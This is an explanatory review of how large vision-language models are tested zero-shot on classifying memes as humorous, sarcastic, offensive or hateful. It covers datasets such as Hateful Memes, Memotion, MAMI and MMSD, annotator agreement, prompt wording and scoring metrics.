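# Zero-shot evaluation of large vision-language models on humour, sarcasm, offence and hate in memes

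## What the models are asked to do

An internet meme is a picture, usually with a short caption, that people copy, alter and pass on. Large vision-language models (LVLMs) are general-purpose AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. In zero-shot meme classification, an LVLM sorts memes into categories such as funny, sarcastic, offensive and hateful. It gets only instructions, with no labelled examples in the prompt and no training on the task. Researchers then compare its answers with labels that people gave to the same memes.

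Much of the interest comes from content moderation. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, point out that people cannot inspect every item posted on the internet, so software has to do part of the work. Older software needs thousands of labelled memes to train on, and Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues (2024), in *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection*, argue that collections covering enough languages, target groups and social settings are extremely hard to assemble. A model that works from instructions alone would avoid this shortage, and could help to end it by labelling memes to train other models. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *AHA-Memes*, paid annotators about $4,000 to label 5,000 Arabic memes, and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label about 66,000 more, though no person has checked the model's labels.

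Other researchers are more interested in what it takes to label a meme correctly than in the labels themselves, because a meme seldom means what it literally shows. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* that a model can reach the correct label from recurring surface patterns and still be unable to explain the joke.

### Picture and caption

Memes are hard for software because their meaning can depend on the text and image together. Kiela and colleagues illustrate this with the caption "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment on its own but becomes an insult when placed over an otherwise harmless photograph of a skunk. They made up this example, and it does not appear in their dataset, Hateful Memes, a collection of 10,000 memes that most later tests of hate detection draw on.

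They then change one half at a time. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the caption a compliment again, while keeping the skunk and changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes the meme a remark about animals. A program that reads only the caption must give the original meme and the rose version the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A program that looks only at the picture fails in the same way on the two skunk versions. The team built harmless counterparts like these, which they call benign confounders, wherever they could for the hateful memes in their dataset.

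The skunk meme relies on what humour researchers call incongruity, a mismatch between what the viewer expects and what the viewer finds. The caption leads the viewer to expect something fragrant. To understand the insult, the viewer also has to know that skunks stink, which neither the picture nor the caption shows. Recognising everything in a picture is therefore not enough to understand a meme. Liang and colleagues note that a model may identify a burning house or a smiling face and still miss the punchline that the parts make together.

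Many memes are simpler than this. The other dataset that recurs in this field is Memotion, about 10,000 memes that Sharma, Bhageria and colleagues (2020) released with *SemEval-2020 Task 8*. They describe one meme mocking a feminist man in which the caption alone makes the joke. Another depends on its picture of a man straining to read a tiny piece of paper, whose expression conveys how few tutorials exist on some technical subject. The most common format is the image macro, a picture with text laid over it, but Huertas-Tato, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *A CLIP-based Siamese Approach for Meme Classification*, also found comic strips, tweets and plain text among the Memotion memes. A good score on a mixed collection may therefore come largely from memes that a text-only program could have handled.

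### Four questions about one meme

Each task puts one question to the model. Some datasets want a yes or a no, others a grade. Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaMemeX*, a dataset of 3,000 memes in Bangla, use grades, and their definitions are a fair guide to what the words mean in this field:

- Humour is the extent to which the meme is intended to amuse (not funny, funny, very funny).
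- Sarcasm is the presence and strength of irony, ridicule or indirect mockery (not, little, very).
- Offence covers insulting, degrading or harmful content, from mild teasing up to harsh humiliation.
- Hate is the top grade of their offence scale. What sets it apart is the target: hostility towards people because of their identity or the community they belong to.

The annotators had to judge what the maker of each meme intended, regardless of their own opinion of it. For humour, they had to decide whether the meme was meant to be funny, even if they did not find it funny.

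Most tests treat hate as a separate yes-or-no question, and the definition is narrower than in everyday usage. Kiela and colleagues define it as a direct or indirect attack on people because of a protected characteristic, which can be race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, caste, immigration status, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or disease. An attack can be violent or dehumanising speech, a claim that the group is inferior, or a call to exclude it. Mocking a hate crime also counts. Insulting a celebrity doesn't count unless the insult involves one of these characteristics, and attacking a terrorist organisation doesn't count either.

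The skunk meme shows that the four questions can have different answers for the same meme. It is humorous because it is a joke, sarcastic because its praise means the opposite, and at least mildly offensive because it in effect tells someone that they stink. But it is not hateful, because "you" could be anybody and the meme attacks no protected group. Kiela and colleagues call it only "mean". The same caption over a photograph of people whom viewers would recognise as immigrants would be an attack on a protected group. Kmainasi and colleagues include this distinction in their guidelines, which label content "not hateful" if it insults without targeting a protected category.

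Even researchers do not always keep to this distinction. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025) describes the skunk pairing as hateful. Sakib and colleagues' example for their "hateful" grade, a meme expressing strong contempt for one man over his remarks against Bangladesh, fits their own definition poorly.

Memes often carry more than one of these labels. In Memotion, 63% of the memes are both humorous and sarcastic, 59% are both sarcastic and offensive, and 50% are both humorous and offensive. In Kmainasi and colleagues' dataset, annotators could choose "humour" or "sarcasm" only for memes they had already judged not hateful, so a cruel joke about a religious minority would count as hateful mockery, not humour. "Humour" therefore covers different memes in the two datasets, and a model's scores on them are not directly comparable.

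### How the model produces an answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that Rizwan and colleagues used in one of the earlier tests, has three parts. The first is a vision encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, each describing one patch of it. This encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their descriptions. The second part, a small connecting network, converts the lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted picture and the written instruction as one sequence, computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. The picking usually involves some chance, so the same meme can get different answers on different runs.

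A conventional classifier returns only a score for each permitted label, whereas an LVLM returns text, which may be the single word "hateful", a paragraph of hedging, or a refusal to discuss the picture.

In zero-shot testing, a model gets no labelled memes, either in the prompt (few-shot prompting) or through further training (fine-tuning). In *On VLMs for Diverse Tasks in Multimodal Meme Classification*, Gavit, Mazumder and colleagues (2025) ran all three set-ups on the same tasks, including humour, sarcasm, offence and misogyny. A zero-shot prompt can still define the labels and include a sample of the answer format. For example, the zero-shot prompt in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample reply with the classification "non-hateful". The reply has no meme attached, so it is not a labelled example, though it could conceivably tilt a model towards that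 answer.

A zero-shot test may still use memes that the model saw in training. Developers train LVLMs on vast collections of pictures and text, much of it from the web, and Sharma and colleagues gathered Memotion through Google's image search. The Hateful Memes pictures are less likely to have been seen, because Kiela and colleagues rebuilt each meme on a licensed stock photograph, but the captions came from memes already in circulation, and researchers have had access to the dataset since 2020. Huertas-Tato and colleagues think CLIP's training data probably included a fair number of memes, since CLIP does so well on Hateful Memes without any adaptation. They acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI could check, because the company had not published the data. CLIP's performance is weak evidence, since a model might do well for other reasons, but any zero-shot result on an old public dataset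 could partly reflect memes seen in training.

### From a meme to a score

Suppose the skunk meme is in a test of hate detection. The tester starts with the image and its gold label, the label that the dataset treats as correct, usually the majority vote of several annotators. Here it is "not hateful". The tester sends the image to the model with a prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues use one that casts the model as a content moderator, tells it to analyse both picture and text, and demands a classification followed by a brief justification. They write the step as

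$$f_\theta(I, T, P) \rightarrow (\hat{y}, J)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model, $I$ the image, $T$ its caption, $P$ the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the predicted label and $J$ the justification. Say the model answers "hateful" and explains that the meme demeans a person. A short program finds the label in the answer and compares it with the gold label. They differ, so the meme counts as an error. Only $\hat{y}$ enters the score, and a model with the right label and a nonsensical justification gets full credit.

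Extracting a label from a model's answer can be difficult. When Selvanayagam and Kurti gave 497 memes from Hateful Memes to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, their program could not interpret 10 of the answers, and another 144 were refusals. Almost a third of the memes therefore had no usable label. A tester has to decide whether to count such memes as errors or leave them out of the calculation.

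Once every meme has two labels, the scores are simple arithmetic. Imagine a test of ten memes, three of them hateful, with the skunk as number 1:

| Memes | Gold label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | not hateful | hateful |
| 3 to 7 | not hateful | not hateful |
| 8, 9 | hateful | hateful |
| 10 | hateful | not hateful |

Accuracy is the share of memes that get the gold label: seven of ten, or 70%.

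Precision and recall look at one class at a time. The model called four memes hateful and was right about two, so its precision on the hateful class is 2/4, or 0.50. Three memes really were hateful and the model found two, so its recall is 2/3, or 0.67. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 0.57. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by calling everything hateful. That trick would find all three hateful memes, for a recall of 1, but precision would fall to 0.30 and F1 to 0.46.

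The same calculation for the "not hateful" class gives a precision of 5/6, a recall of 5/7 and an F1 of 0.77. A macro score is the average of the class scores, with equal weight for each class however rare it is. Macro-F1 here is the average of 0.57 and 0.77, which is 0.67.

Whether 70% accuracy is good depends on the majority baseline, the score from always answering with the most common class. A program that ignores the picture and answers "not hateful" for all ten memes also scores 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 on the "not hateful" class and zero on the hateful class, because it finds no hateful memes, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. The model has the same accuracy as this program but a much higher macro-F1. *MIND* (2025), a study of zero-shot detection of harmful memes, treats macro-F1 as the more important measure because the classes are unequal in size.

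The baseline varies widely between datasets. Half the memes in the Hateful Memes test set are hateful, so giving the same answer every time yields 50% accuracy. In the Bangla collection of Sakib and colleagues, 81.3% of the memes have the gold label "funny", so always answering "funny" yields 81.3% accuracy.

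## How the human labels are made

A score is only as reliable as the gold labels behind it, and labelling methods vary widely across the main test sets. They range from annotators with hours of training, and experts to settle their disputes, to a program that looks for the hashtag #sarcasm.

### Votes, experts and hashtags

Memotion relied on crowd workers. Sharma and colleagues searched for memes on 52 popular subjects, such as Trump and the Minions, and sent about 14,000 of them to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Five workers graded each meme and the majority vote became the gold label. After filtering, 9,871 memes remained, of which 1,879 form the test set. The grades fell as follows:

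| Task | Lowest grade | Second | Third | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | not funny, 24.2% | funny, 33.9% | very funny, 31.3% | hilarious, 10.6% |
| Sarcasm | not sarcastic, 21.0% | general, 48.0% | twisted meaning, 24.5% | very twisted, 6.5% |
| Offence | not offensive, 36.0% | slightly, 36.9% | very offensive, 23.4% | highly offensive, 3.7% |

In the yes-or-no version of the task, any grade above the lowest counts as a yes, so 76% of the memes are labelled humorous, 79% sarcastic and 64% offensive.

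These grades may be unreliable. Five votes spread over four grades can split two, two and one, and Sharma and colleagues give no rule for such ties. "Twisted meaning" sounds more like a type of sarcasm than an amount of it. The number of annotators is also in some doubt, since *NIT-Agartala-NLP-Team at SemEval-2020 Task 8* (2020), a paper by a competing team, reports two per meme. The organisers are the better authority on their own dataset, but they did not report how often their annotators agreed.

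Kiela and colleagues put far more work into labelling Hateful Memes. They hired an annotation company, trained its staff for four hours on their definition of hate, and ran three practice rounds with feedback. They narrowed more than a million images posted in public American social media groups to about 46,000 candidate memes. They dropped every meme that contained a slur, because a slur reveals the label from the text alone. Annotators then rated the rebuilt memes as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful or unsure. The paper gives the number of ratings per meme as three in one place and five in another. The majority decided most cases, experts decided the badly split ones, and the team discarded any meme on which the experts also disagreed. An expert also checked every label in the test set. The whole process took an average of 27 minutes of annotators' time per finished meme.

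The test set contains about 1,000 memes in fixed proportions. In 40% of them, the hate depends on the picture and caption together, and in another 10%, either the picture or the caption is hateful by itself. Another 40% are benign confounders, half with a new caption and half with a new picture. The last 10% are ordinary harmless memes. When a new group of trained annotators labelled the test set, they matched the gold labels 84.7% of the time, with agreement between 83% and 87% in each of the ten batches.

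For misogyny the usual test is MAMI, which Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, built from social media and meme websites. They searched partly in forums hostile to women, so the even split between misogynous and other memes, in both the 10,000 training memes and the 1,000 test memes, is a design choice and no guide to how common misogyny is. Three crowd workers labelled each meme and two votes out of three decided. The workers also marked the type of misogyny, and one meme could have several:

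| Type | Among 5,000 misogynous training memes | Among 500 misogynous test memes |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 2,810 (56%) | 350 (70%) |
| Objectification | 2,202 (44%) | 348 (70%) |
| Shaming | 1,274 (25%) | 146 (29%) |
| Violence | 953 (19%) | 153 (31%) |

Objectification is much more common in the test set than in the training set, so scores for that label on the two sets aren't directly comparable.

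The best-known sarcasm collection, MMSD, contains tweets with pictures, only some of which would count as memes. Cai, Cai and Wan (2019), in *Multi-Modal Sarcasm Detection in Twitter with Hierarchical Fusion Model*, labelled a tweet as sarcastic if its writer had added a hashtag such as #sarcasm, and as not sarcastic otherwise, which gave 10,560 sarcastic tweets and 14,075 others. They checked the labels by hand only in the development and test sets, which together make up about a fifth of the collection. A hashtag has one advantage over a vote, because it comes from the person who knows what the tweet meant. But many people are sarcastic without using such a hashtag, and the method labels their tweets as not sarcastic.

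Hashtags and emoji also gave clues to the labels. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MMSD2.0*, found that sarcastic tweets contained more hashtags of every kind, and that 81% of the emoji appeared in only one of the two classes. After training on MMSD, RoBERTa, a text-only language model, got 94% of the test labels right. The best earlier model, which used both text and picture, got 87%. Qin and colleagues removed the hashtags and emoji and had crowd workers recheck every "not sarcastic" label. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 80% on the corrected collection.

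They write that this correction changed over half of the samples. Their class counts show that about 1,090 labels changed to "sarcastic", or 8% of the labels they rechecked, so "over half" probably describes how many tweets the workers looked at. Nobody rechecked the tweets that already counted as sarcastic.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators sort 100 memes into hateful and not hateful. Each calls 50 of them hateful, and they give the same label to 80. That is less impressive than it sounds, since two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

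$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. With $p_o = 0.80$ and $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$, kappa is 0.60, which means the agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

Suppose the same two people sort 100 memes into funny and not funny. Each calls 85 of them funny, and they again agree on 80. Chance alone would produce agreement of $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$, so kappa drops to 0.22. When one label dominates, as "funny" does in Memotion, a high percentage of agreement can be only slightly better than chance.

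Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. The published figures for the main datasets are these:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Memotion | five crowd workers per meme | none |
| Hateful Memes | trained annotators, with experts for disputes | 0.68 |
| MAMI | three crowd workers per meme | 0.58 for misogyny, 0.34 for its type |
| MMSD | hashtags, partly checked by hand | none |
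| MMSD2.0 | screened crowd workers, with experts for undecided cases | 0.81 |

MAMI's agreement score of 0.34 is low even though Fersini and colleagues gave partial credit when two workers chose overlapping sets of types. Annotators agreed much more on whether a meme demeans women than on how it does so.

Without an agreement figure for Memotion, we can't directly compare how well annotators agree on hate and on graded humour. The nearest substitute is *D-HUMOR* (Kasu, Rehman and colleagues, 2025), for which three trained students labelled 4,379 Reddit memes. They reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a meme contained dark humour, meaning jokes about subjects such as death or disability. That is about the same as the annotators of Hateful Memes reached. The students' kappa was only 0.59 on whether the humour was mild, moderate or severe.

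Much of that drop comes from near misses. A weighted kappa counts a disagreement between "mild" and "moderate" as smaller than one between "mild" and "severe", and with this weighting the agreement scores for the three pairs of students rose from 0.46–0.77 to 0.69–0.87. Most tests of models give no partial credit for near misses. If a Memotion meme has the gold label "hilarious", a model that answers "very funny" gets the same score as one that answers "not funny". Gavit and colleagues name this strict scoring among the reasons for low results on sarcasm and offence.

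For sarcasm, the agreement score of 0.81 in MMSD2.0 shows that people can agree on a yes-or-no label at least as well as they do on hate. However, the score compares the dataset's labels for 1,000 tweets with those of one new annotator, and Qin and colleagues admitted only annotators who had scored 85% on a trial set checked by experts. This screening would have excluded people whose sense of sarcasm differed from the experts', so it raises agreement partly by making the annotators more alike.

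### The same memes in five countries

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, chose annotators who were likely to differ. They took 300 English memes on religion, nationality, ethnicity, transgender people and political issues, leaving out wordplay and any meme whose caption gave away whether it was hateful. They used Google Translate to translate the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and two native speakers of each language corrected the results. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled every meme in their own language, using the United Nations' definition of hate speech. Each country's label for a meme was the majority vote of its annotators.

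American annotators called 51% of the memes hateful, the lowest share of the five countries, and Chinese annotators called 63% hateful, the highest. On average, two countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often, at 78%, and the United States and India least often, at 67%. All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes.

Any small groups of people would disagree to some extent. To measure this, Bui and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of five annotations for each meme, ignoring nationality, and compared the groups' majority votes. These agreed 79% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The 74% average agreement between countries is therefore lower than random grouping would plausibly produce, and the 67% between the United States and India is much lower. But agreement in the three closest pairs, Germany with each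 of Mexico, the United States and China, did not differ significantly from agreement between random groups.

An annotator's nationality can affect whether they label a meme hateful. Only the German annotators judged a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" to be hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, which set off a national argument about refugees. A reader who has never heard of that night is unlikely to see the meme as an attack on anyone.

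Bui and colleagues also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the two countries' labels differed. About 85% of the explanations cited culture, such as social norms or stereotypes unknown in one country, while 10% cited ambiguity and 5% cited language errors. The question may have inflated the cultural share, because people told that labels differ between two countries will tend to look for a difference between the countries.

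The team then tested five LVLMs from 2024 without examples. Across 50 combinations of model, language and input format, 42 matched the American labels best. Given the English memes, OpenAI's GPT-4o had these accuracies:

| Country whose labels count as correct | GPT-4o accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.8% | 51% |
| Germany | 72.2% | 59% |
| Mexico | 69.2% | 55% |
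| China | 68.7% | 63% |
| India | 63.1% | 60% |

GPT-4o did barely better on the Indian labels than a program that calls everything hateful. Writing the prompt in the annotators' language did not significantly change how well GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, the best open model, matched their labels. Naming the country in the prompt tended to lower accuracy.

The choice of memes may explain part of the American advantage. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, object that translated English memes miss much of what is particular to other cultures. They tested models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), on memes that originated in six languages, and they too report a lean towards Western norms.

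### How high could a score go?

If people disagree about the labels, even an excellent model will get some of them "wrong". A simple calculation gives an idea of how many. Assume that every meme has one correct label, and that two annotators each miss it at the same rate $q$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement of 74% means

$$(1-q)^2 + q^2 = 0.74$$

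which gives $q \approx 0.15$. Each annotator matches the correct label about 85% of the time. A model that was never wrong would score about 85% against either annotator's labels, and a model exactly as fallible as the annotators would score 74%.

Multi3Hate measures agreement between the majority votes of two countries, not between two individual annotators. GPT-4o matches the American labels 75.8% of the time, which is roughly how often one country's labels match another's, and slightly less often than Germany's labels match the American ones (78%).

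The weakest assumption here is that errors are independent, which doesn't fit Bui and colleagues' figures. If errors were independent at this rate, the five countries would be unanimous on 43% of the memes, split four to one on 40%, and split three to two on 17%. The actual shares were 44%, 30% and 26%. Three-to-two splits are more common than independent errors would produce, which suggests that disagreement is concentrated on particular memes.

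Agreement within each country supports the same conclusion. Bui and colleagues report an average Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, of 0.43. On a roughly balanced set, that corresponds to two individuals agreeing on about 72% of the memes. If their errors were independent, each person would be right 83% of the time, a vote of five would be right 96% of the time, and two such votes would agree on 93% of the memes, but the random groups agreed on 79%. Voting cancels errors that fall on different memes, but it does little for a meme that splits readers evenly.

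The other assumptions can fail too. If one annotator were always right, the other would have to be wrong 26% of the time to produce the same 74% agreement. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes, they will sometimes agree when both are wrong, and their labels will be less accurate than the formula implies. A model that makes the same mistakes could then score above 85%. So 85% is only a rough indication of where scores stop meaning much.

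The similarity between this figure and the 84.7% human accuracy on Hateful Memes is a coincidence. The 84.7% measures how often individual annotators agreed with expert-checked labels, on a set from which the most disputed memes had already been removed. A model could exceed it by applying the definition better than the average annotator does.

### Mistakes or different readings

Researchers who use majority labels generally treat disagreement as error. Huertas-Tato and colleagues point out that most meme datasets are labelled by a vote among about three annotators, so the labels may be unreliable, and that hardly anyone has studied how unreliable. They call rating humour, sarcasm and offence error-prone. On this view, the remedy is more annotators, better training and expert review.

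The case is strongest for hate, where annotators apply a written definition and can misapply it. Someone who labels an insult to a celebrity as hate under Kiela and colleagues' rules has made a mistake. Moderators also have to remove a meme or leave it up, and Kiela and colleagues rejected a category between hateful and normal partly because it would make that decision harder to act on.

The opposing view is that a vote can discard the labels of readers who understood the meme. Bates, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *A Template Is All You Meme*, describe memes as communication within a group, whose meaning can be opaque to everyone else. If so, the minority in a vote may be the only people who understood the meme. If Bui and colleagues had pooled the votes of all five countries, the Cologne meme would probably have been labelled harmless, with the German votes counted as errors. Their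 comparison with random groups is the best evidence for this view, because careless mistakes would not correlate with nationality.

Nationality explains only part of the disagreement. Random groups differed on 21% of the memes, and groups sorted by country differed on 26%. The rest could be carelessness or real differences between individuals, and agreement figures alone can't separate the two. In Kasu and colleagues' study, two of the students agreed closely on what counted as dark humour (a kappa of 0.86), while the third agreed less well with both (0.66 and 0.59). A majority vote would overrule the third student, whether that student was less careful or had a different idea of what makes a joke dark.

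Humour labels are harder to call mistaken, because a person who doesn't find a meme funny isn't wrong. Sakib and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking annotators to judge what the maker intended, which is a matter of fact, though annotators have to guess it.

An alternative to the majority label is to keep all the votes and score a model against their distribution. Suppose three of five annotators call a meme hateful. The majority label is "hateful", exactly as if all five had agreed. Scoring against the distribution keeps the 60% and compares it with $p$, the probability the model gives to "hateful", which a tester can estimate by running the same prompt many times. A common measure is the cross-entropy:

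$$L = -\left[0.6 \ln p + 0.4 \ln (1-p)\right]$$

The loss $L$ is smallest, at 0.67, when $p$ is 0.6. A model that gives a 99% probability that the meme is hateful matches the majority label, but its loss is 1.85 because it gives only 1% to the answer that two readers in five chose. Bui and colleagues partly address this by scoring each model against five national labels separately, although each of those is still a majority vote.

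This kind of scoring needs datasets that include the individual votes, with more votes per meme than most datasets have. If 60% of all readers would call a meme hateful, most of a random group of five will still call it "not hateful" about 32% of the time.

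## From prompt to predicted label

The model's label, like the gold label, depends on choices that people make. Changing the question, the permitted answers or the way a label is read from the reply can change the label for the same model and the same meme.

### Writing the question

Take the skunk meme, whose gold label is "not hateful", and two possible prompts:

> Is this meme hateful? Answer yes or no.

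> A hateful meme attacks people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, sex or disability. Insulting someone for any other reason is not hateful. Is this meme hateful? Answer yes or no.

The first prompt does not define "hateful". In everyday speech, telling people that they stink is hateful, so "yes" is a reasonable answer. The second prompt rules out that meaning, so the right answer is "no". A model that fails with the first prompt may therefore still have interpreted the meme correctly.

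Asking a model whether a meme is hateful without defining hate can also lead it to miss hate. Van and Wu (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, asked GPT-4o this about a meme that showed a dancing couple with a caption about converting a dishwasher into a weed eater. GPT-4o answered no and described the meme as lighthearted. "Dishwasher" is also demeaning slang for a woman, and Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, give it as an example of slang that a model failed to recognise. A definition of hate that mentions sex helps only if the model knows the slang.

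In their prompt, Van and Wu include Kiela and colleagues' definition of hate and explain that the hate may lie in the picture, the caption or the two together. GPT-4o reached 75.5% accuracy on the Hateful Memes test set with this prompt. They credit the definition for this accuracy, but they compare their results with those of other models given simpler prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the definition's effect. Rizwan and colleagues kept the models the same and varied the prompt, adding a definition, the caption as text, or both.

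Definitions also differ between testers. The prompt in *Yuvion VL* (2026), a paper on a content-safety model, defines a hateful meme as one that uses "the combination of image and text" to attack people. Taken literally, this definition excludes a racist caption over an unrelated landscape, which would be labelled hateful in Hateful Memes.

When the caption is supplied as text, the model doesn't need to read it from the image. In Van and Wu's tests, this raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro Vision (2023) from 66.1% to 67.3%. GPT-4o was slightly less accurate with the caption (75.0%) than without it, and on a second test set of 2,000 memes its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 72.9%. Van and Wu do not explain the drop.

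### Choosing the options

Giving a model fewer options can lower its accuracy. Sun and colleagues tested nine models on 1,178 posts, each an image with a text, many with captions written by other models. They ran the test once with six options (not hateful, and five kinds of hate such as racist and sexist) and once with two. Six options should be harder, because a model can notice the hate and still name the wrong kind. Seven of the nine models did score higher with two options, but the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) fell from 80.5% to 74.3%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 70.1% to 67.6%. Merging the five kinds of hate into one cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, so GPT-5 must have judged some posts differently in the two tests. Perhaps the named kinds gave it something specific to look for.

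The order of the options can also affect the predicted label, because some models are biased towards answers in a certain position or with a certain letter. Testers can check for this by rerunning the test with the options in a different order.

Where a dataset has several labels per meme, the tester can ask about each in a separate prompt or request them all in one reply. A single reply takes less computation, but each label the model writes can influence the ones after it. For example, the model may be less likely to write "very offensive" after writing "very funny". A formatting mistake in a single reply can also make all the labels unreadable.

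The position of the label in the reply also matters. Chowdhury and colleagues ask for the label before the justification, so the justification cannot affect the label. Van and Wu ask for a short explanation first, which makes the label depend on it. This is a mild form of chain-of-thought prompting. *Yuvion VL* requires a one-word reply.

### One set of tweets, twelve prompts

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes*, measured how much such choices matter for sarcasm. They took the 2,409 tweets with pictures in the MMSD2.0 test set, of which 1,037 have the gold label "sarcastic", and gave them to 12 open models from 2023 and 2024. The models ranged from 2 billion to 76 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model did four tasks:

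- label the tweet sarcastic or non-sarcastic;
- do the same with "neutral" as a third option;
- score from 0 to 1 how well a sarcastic reading fits;
- score from 0 to 1 how well a literal reading fits.

Each task had three prompts that differed only in wording, giving 12 prompts per model and about 347,000 answers in all. The models normally picked the most probable next word, so chance had little to do with the differences in their answers.

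Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent each model was across the three prompt wordings. Agreement was higher when the models chose a label than when they scored a reading. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters were generally more sensitive to wording than those with more than 70 billion, though two small ones, SmolVLM and Phi-3.5, were fairly consistent. Even when two wordings produced the same label, the explanations differed noticeably, with an average similarity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

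A model can give the same labels across prompt wordings and still be inaccurate. InternVL2-8B labelled every tweet sarcastic under all three wordings, and its accuracy was 43%, lower than the 57% it would have reached by labelling every tweet non-sarcastic.

The labels also varied between models. After a majority vote over the three wordings, the share of tweets labelled sarcastic ranged from 11% for Llama 3.2 to 100% for InternVL2-8B. When Chen and colleagues pooled the votes of all 12 models, the vote was tied on 18% of the tweets. The majority label was correct for 73% of the rest, while the best single model, Qwen2-VL-72B, was correct for 78.5% of the full set.

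Changing the task had a much larger effect on some models. Chen and colleagues turned the scores into labels, counting a tweet as sarcastic if the sarcastic reading scored above 0.5 or the literal reading scored below 0.5. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Accuracy when asked for a label | Called sarcastic when asked for a label | Called sarcastic when scoring the sarcastic reading | Called sarcastic when scoring the literal reading |
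|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 78.5% | 38.3% | 62.6% | 11.5% |
| InternVL2-76B | 76.9% | 45.8% | 52.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.5% | 45.9% | 98.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 60.2% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 95.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.8% | 15.7% | 100% | 0.2% |

Qwen2-VL-7B classified almost every tweet as sarcastic when prompted about sarcasm, but almost none when prompted about the literal meaning. Llama 3.2 did the reverse because it gave low scores to both readings.

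Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that sarcasm is subjective and that a yes-or-no label is too rigid for it. A tweet can support both readings, so two high scores don't contradict each other. But 98.6% and 0.5% are too extreme to reflect ambiguity in the tweets, and a simpler explanation is that the model's answer follows whichever reading the prompt suggests. If the models were detecting real ambiguity, they should also roughly agree on which tweets are ambiguous. No tweet was labelled "neutral" by all 12 models, although this is a strict test because several of them hardly ever used that option.

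### Getting a label out of the answer

Most testers have the model write a reply and then search it for a label. A careless search can pick the opposite label, because "non-hateful" contains "hateful", as does a sentence such as "this is not a hateful meme". Fixed reply formats reduce this problem, but models do not always follow them. When a reply in Chen and colleagues' study ran too long, they cut the word limit in the prompt by ten words at a time. If that failed, they made the model's choice of words increasingly random until they got a valid answer.

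The other method uses the probabilities that the model computes before it writes anything. Cao, Lee and Jiang (2024), in *Modularized Networks for Few-shot Hateful Meme Detection*, have the model answer "Yes" or "No" and read off the probability of each as the first word of the reply. The larger of the two gives the label. Models can spell one answer in several ways, so *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), a study of text models, adds up the versions with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Suppose the versions of "yes" total 0.35 and those of "no" total 0.45, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. The label is "no", and the model's score for "hateful" is

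$$s = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} = \frac{0.35}{0.80} \approx 0.44$$

This method always produces a label, even when the model would refuse to answer. A model about to write "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" puts most of its probability on "I'm", but "yes" and "no" still have tiny probabilities, and the larger one determines the label. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-word probabilities with written answers on multiple-choice questions for text models. It found that the probabilities often misrepresent the written answer, especially where the topic makes refusals likely. They also depended more on the prompt's format and the position of the options than written answers did. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, except in a model whose first-word probabilities already matched what it wrote. Neither study used memes, but hateful memes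 are the kind of sensitive material that provokes refusals.

### A score without a threshold

The advantage of probabilities is that they rank the memes. A label says only which side of a threshold a meme falls on, usually 0.5, while a score also shows how far. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the ranking. The curve plots the share of hateful memes that the model catches against the share of harmless memes that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it has a simple meaning:

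$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{hateful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{hateful}} = s_{\text{harmless}})$$

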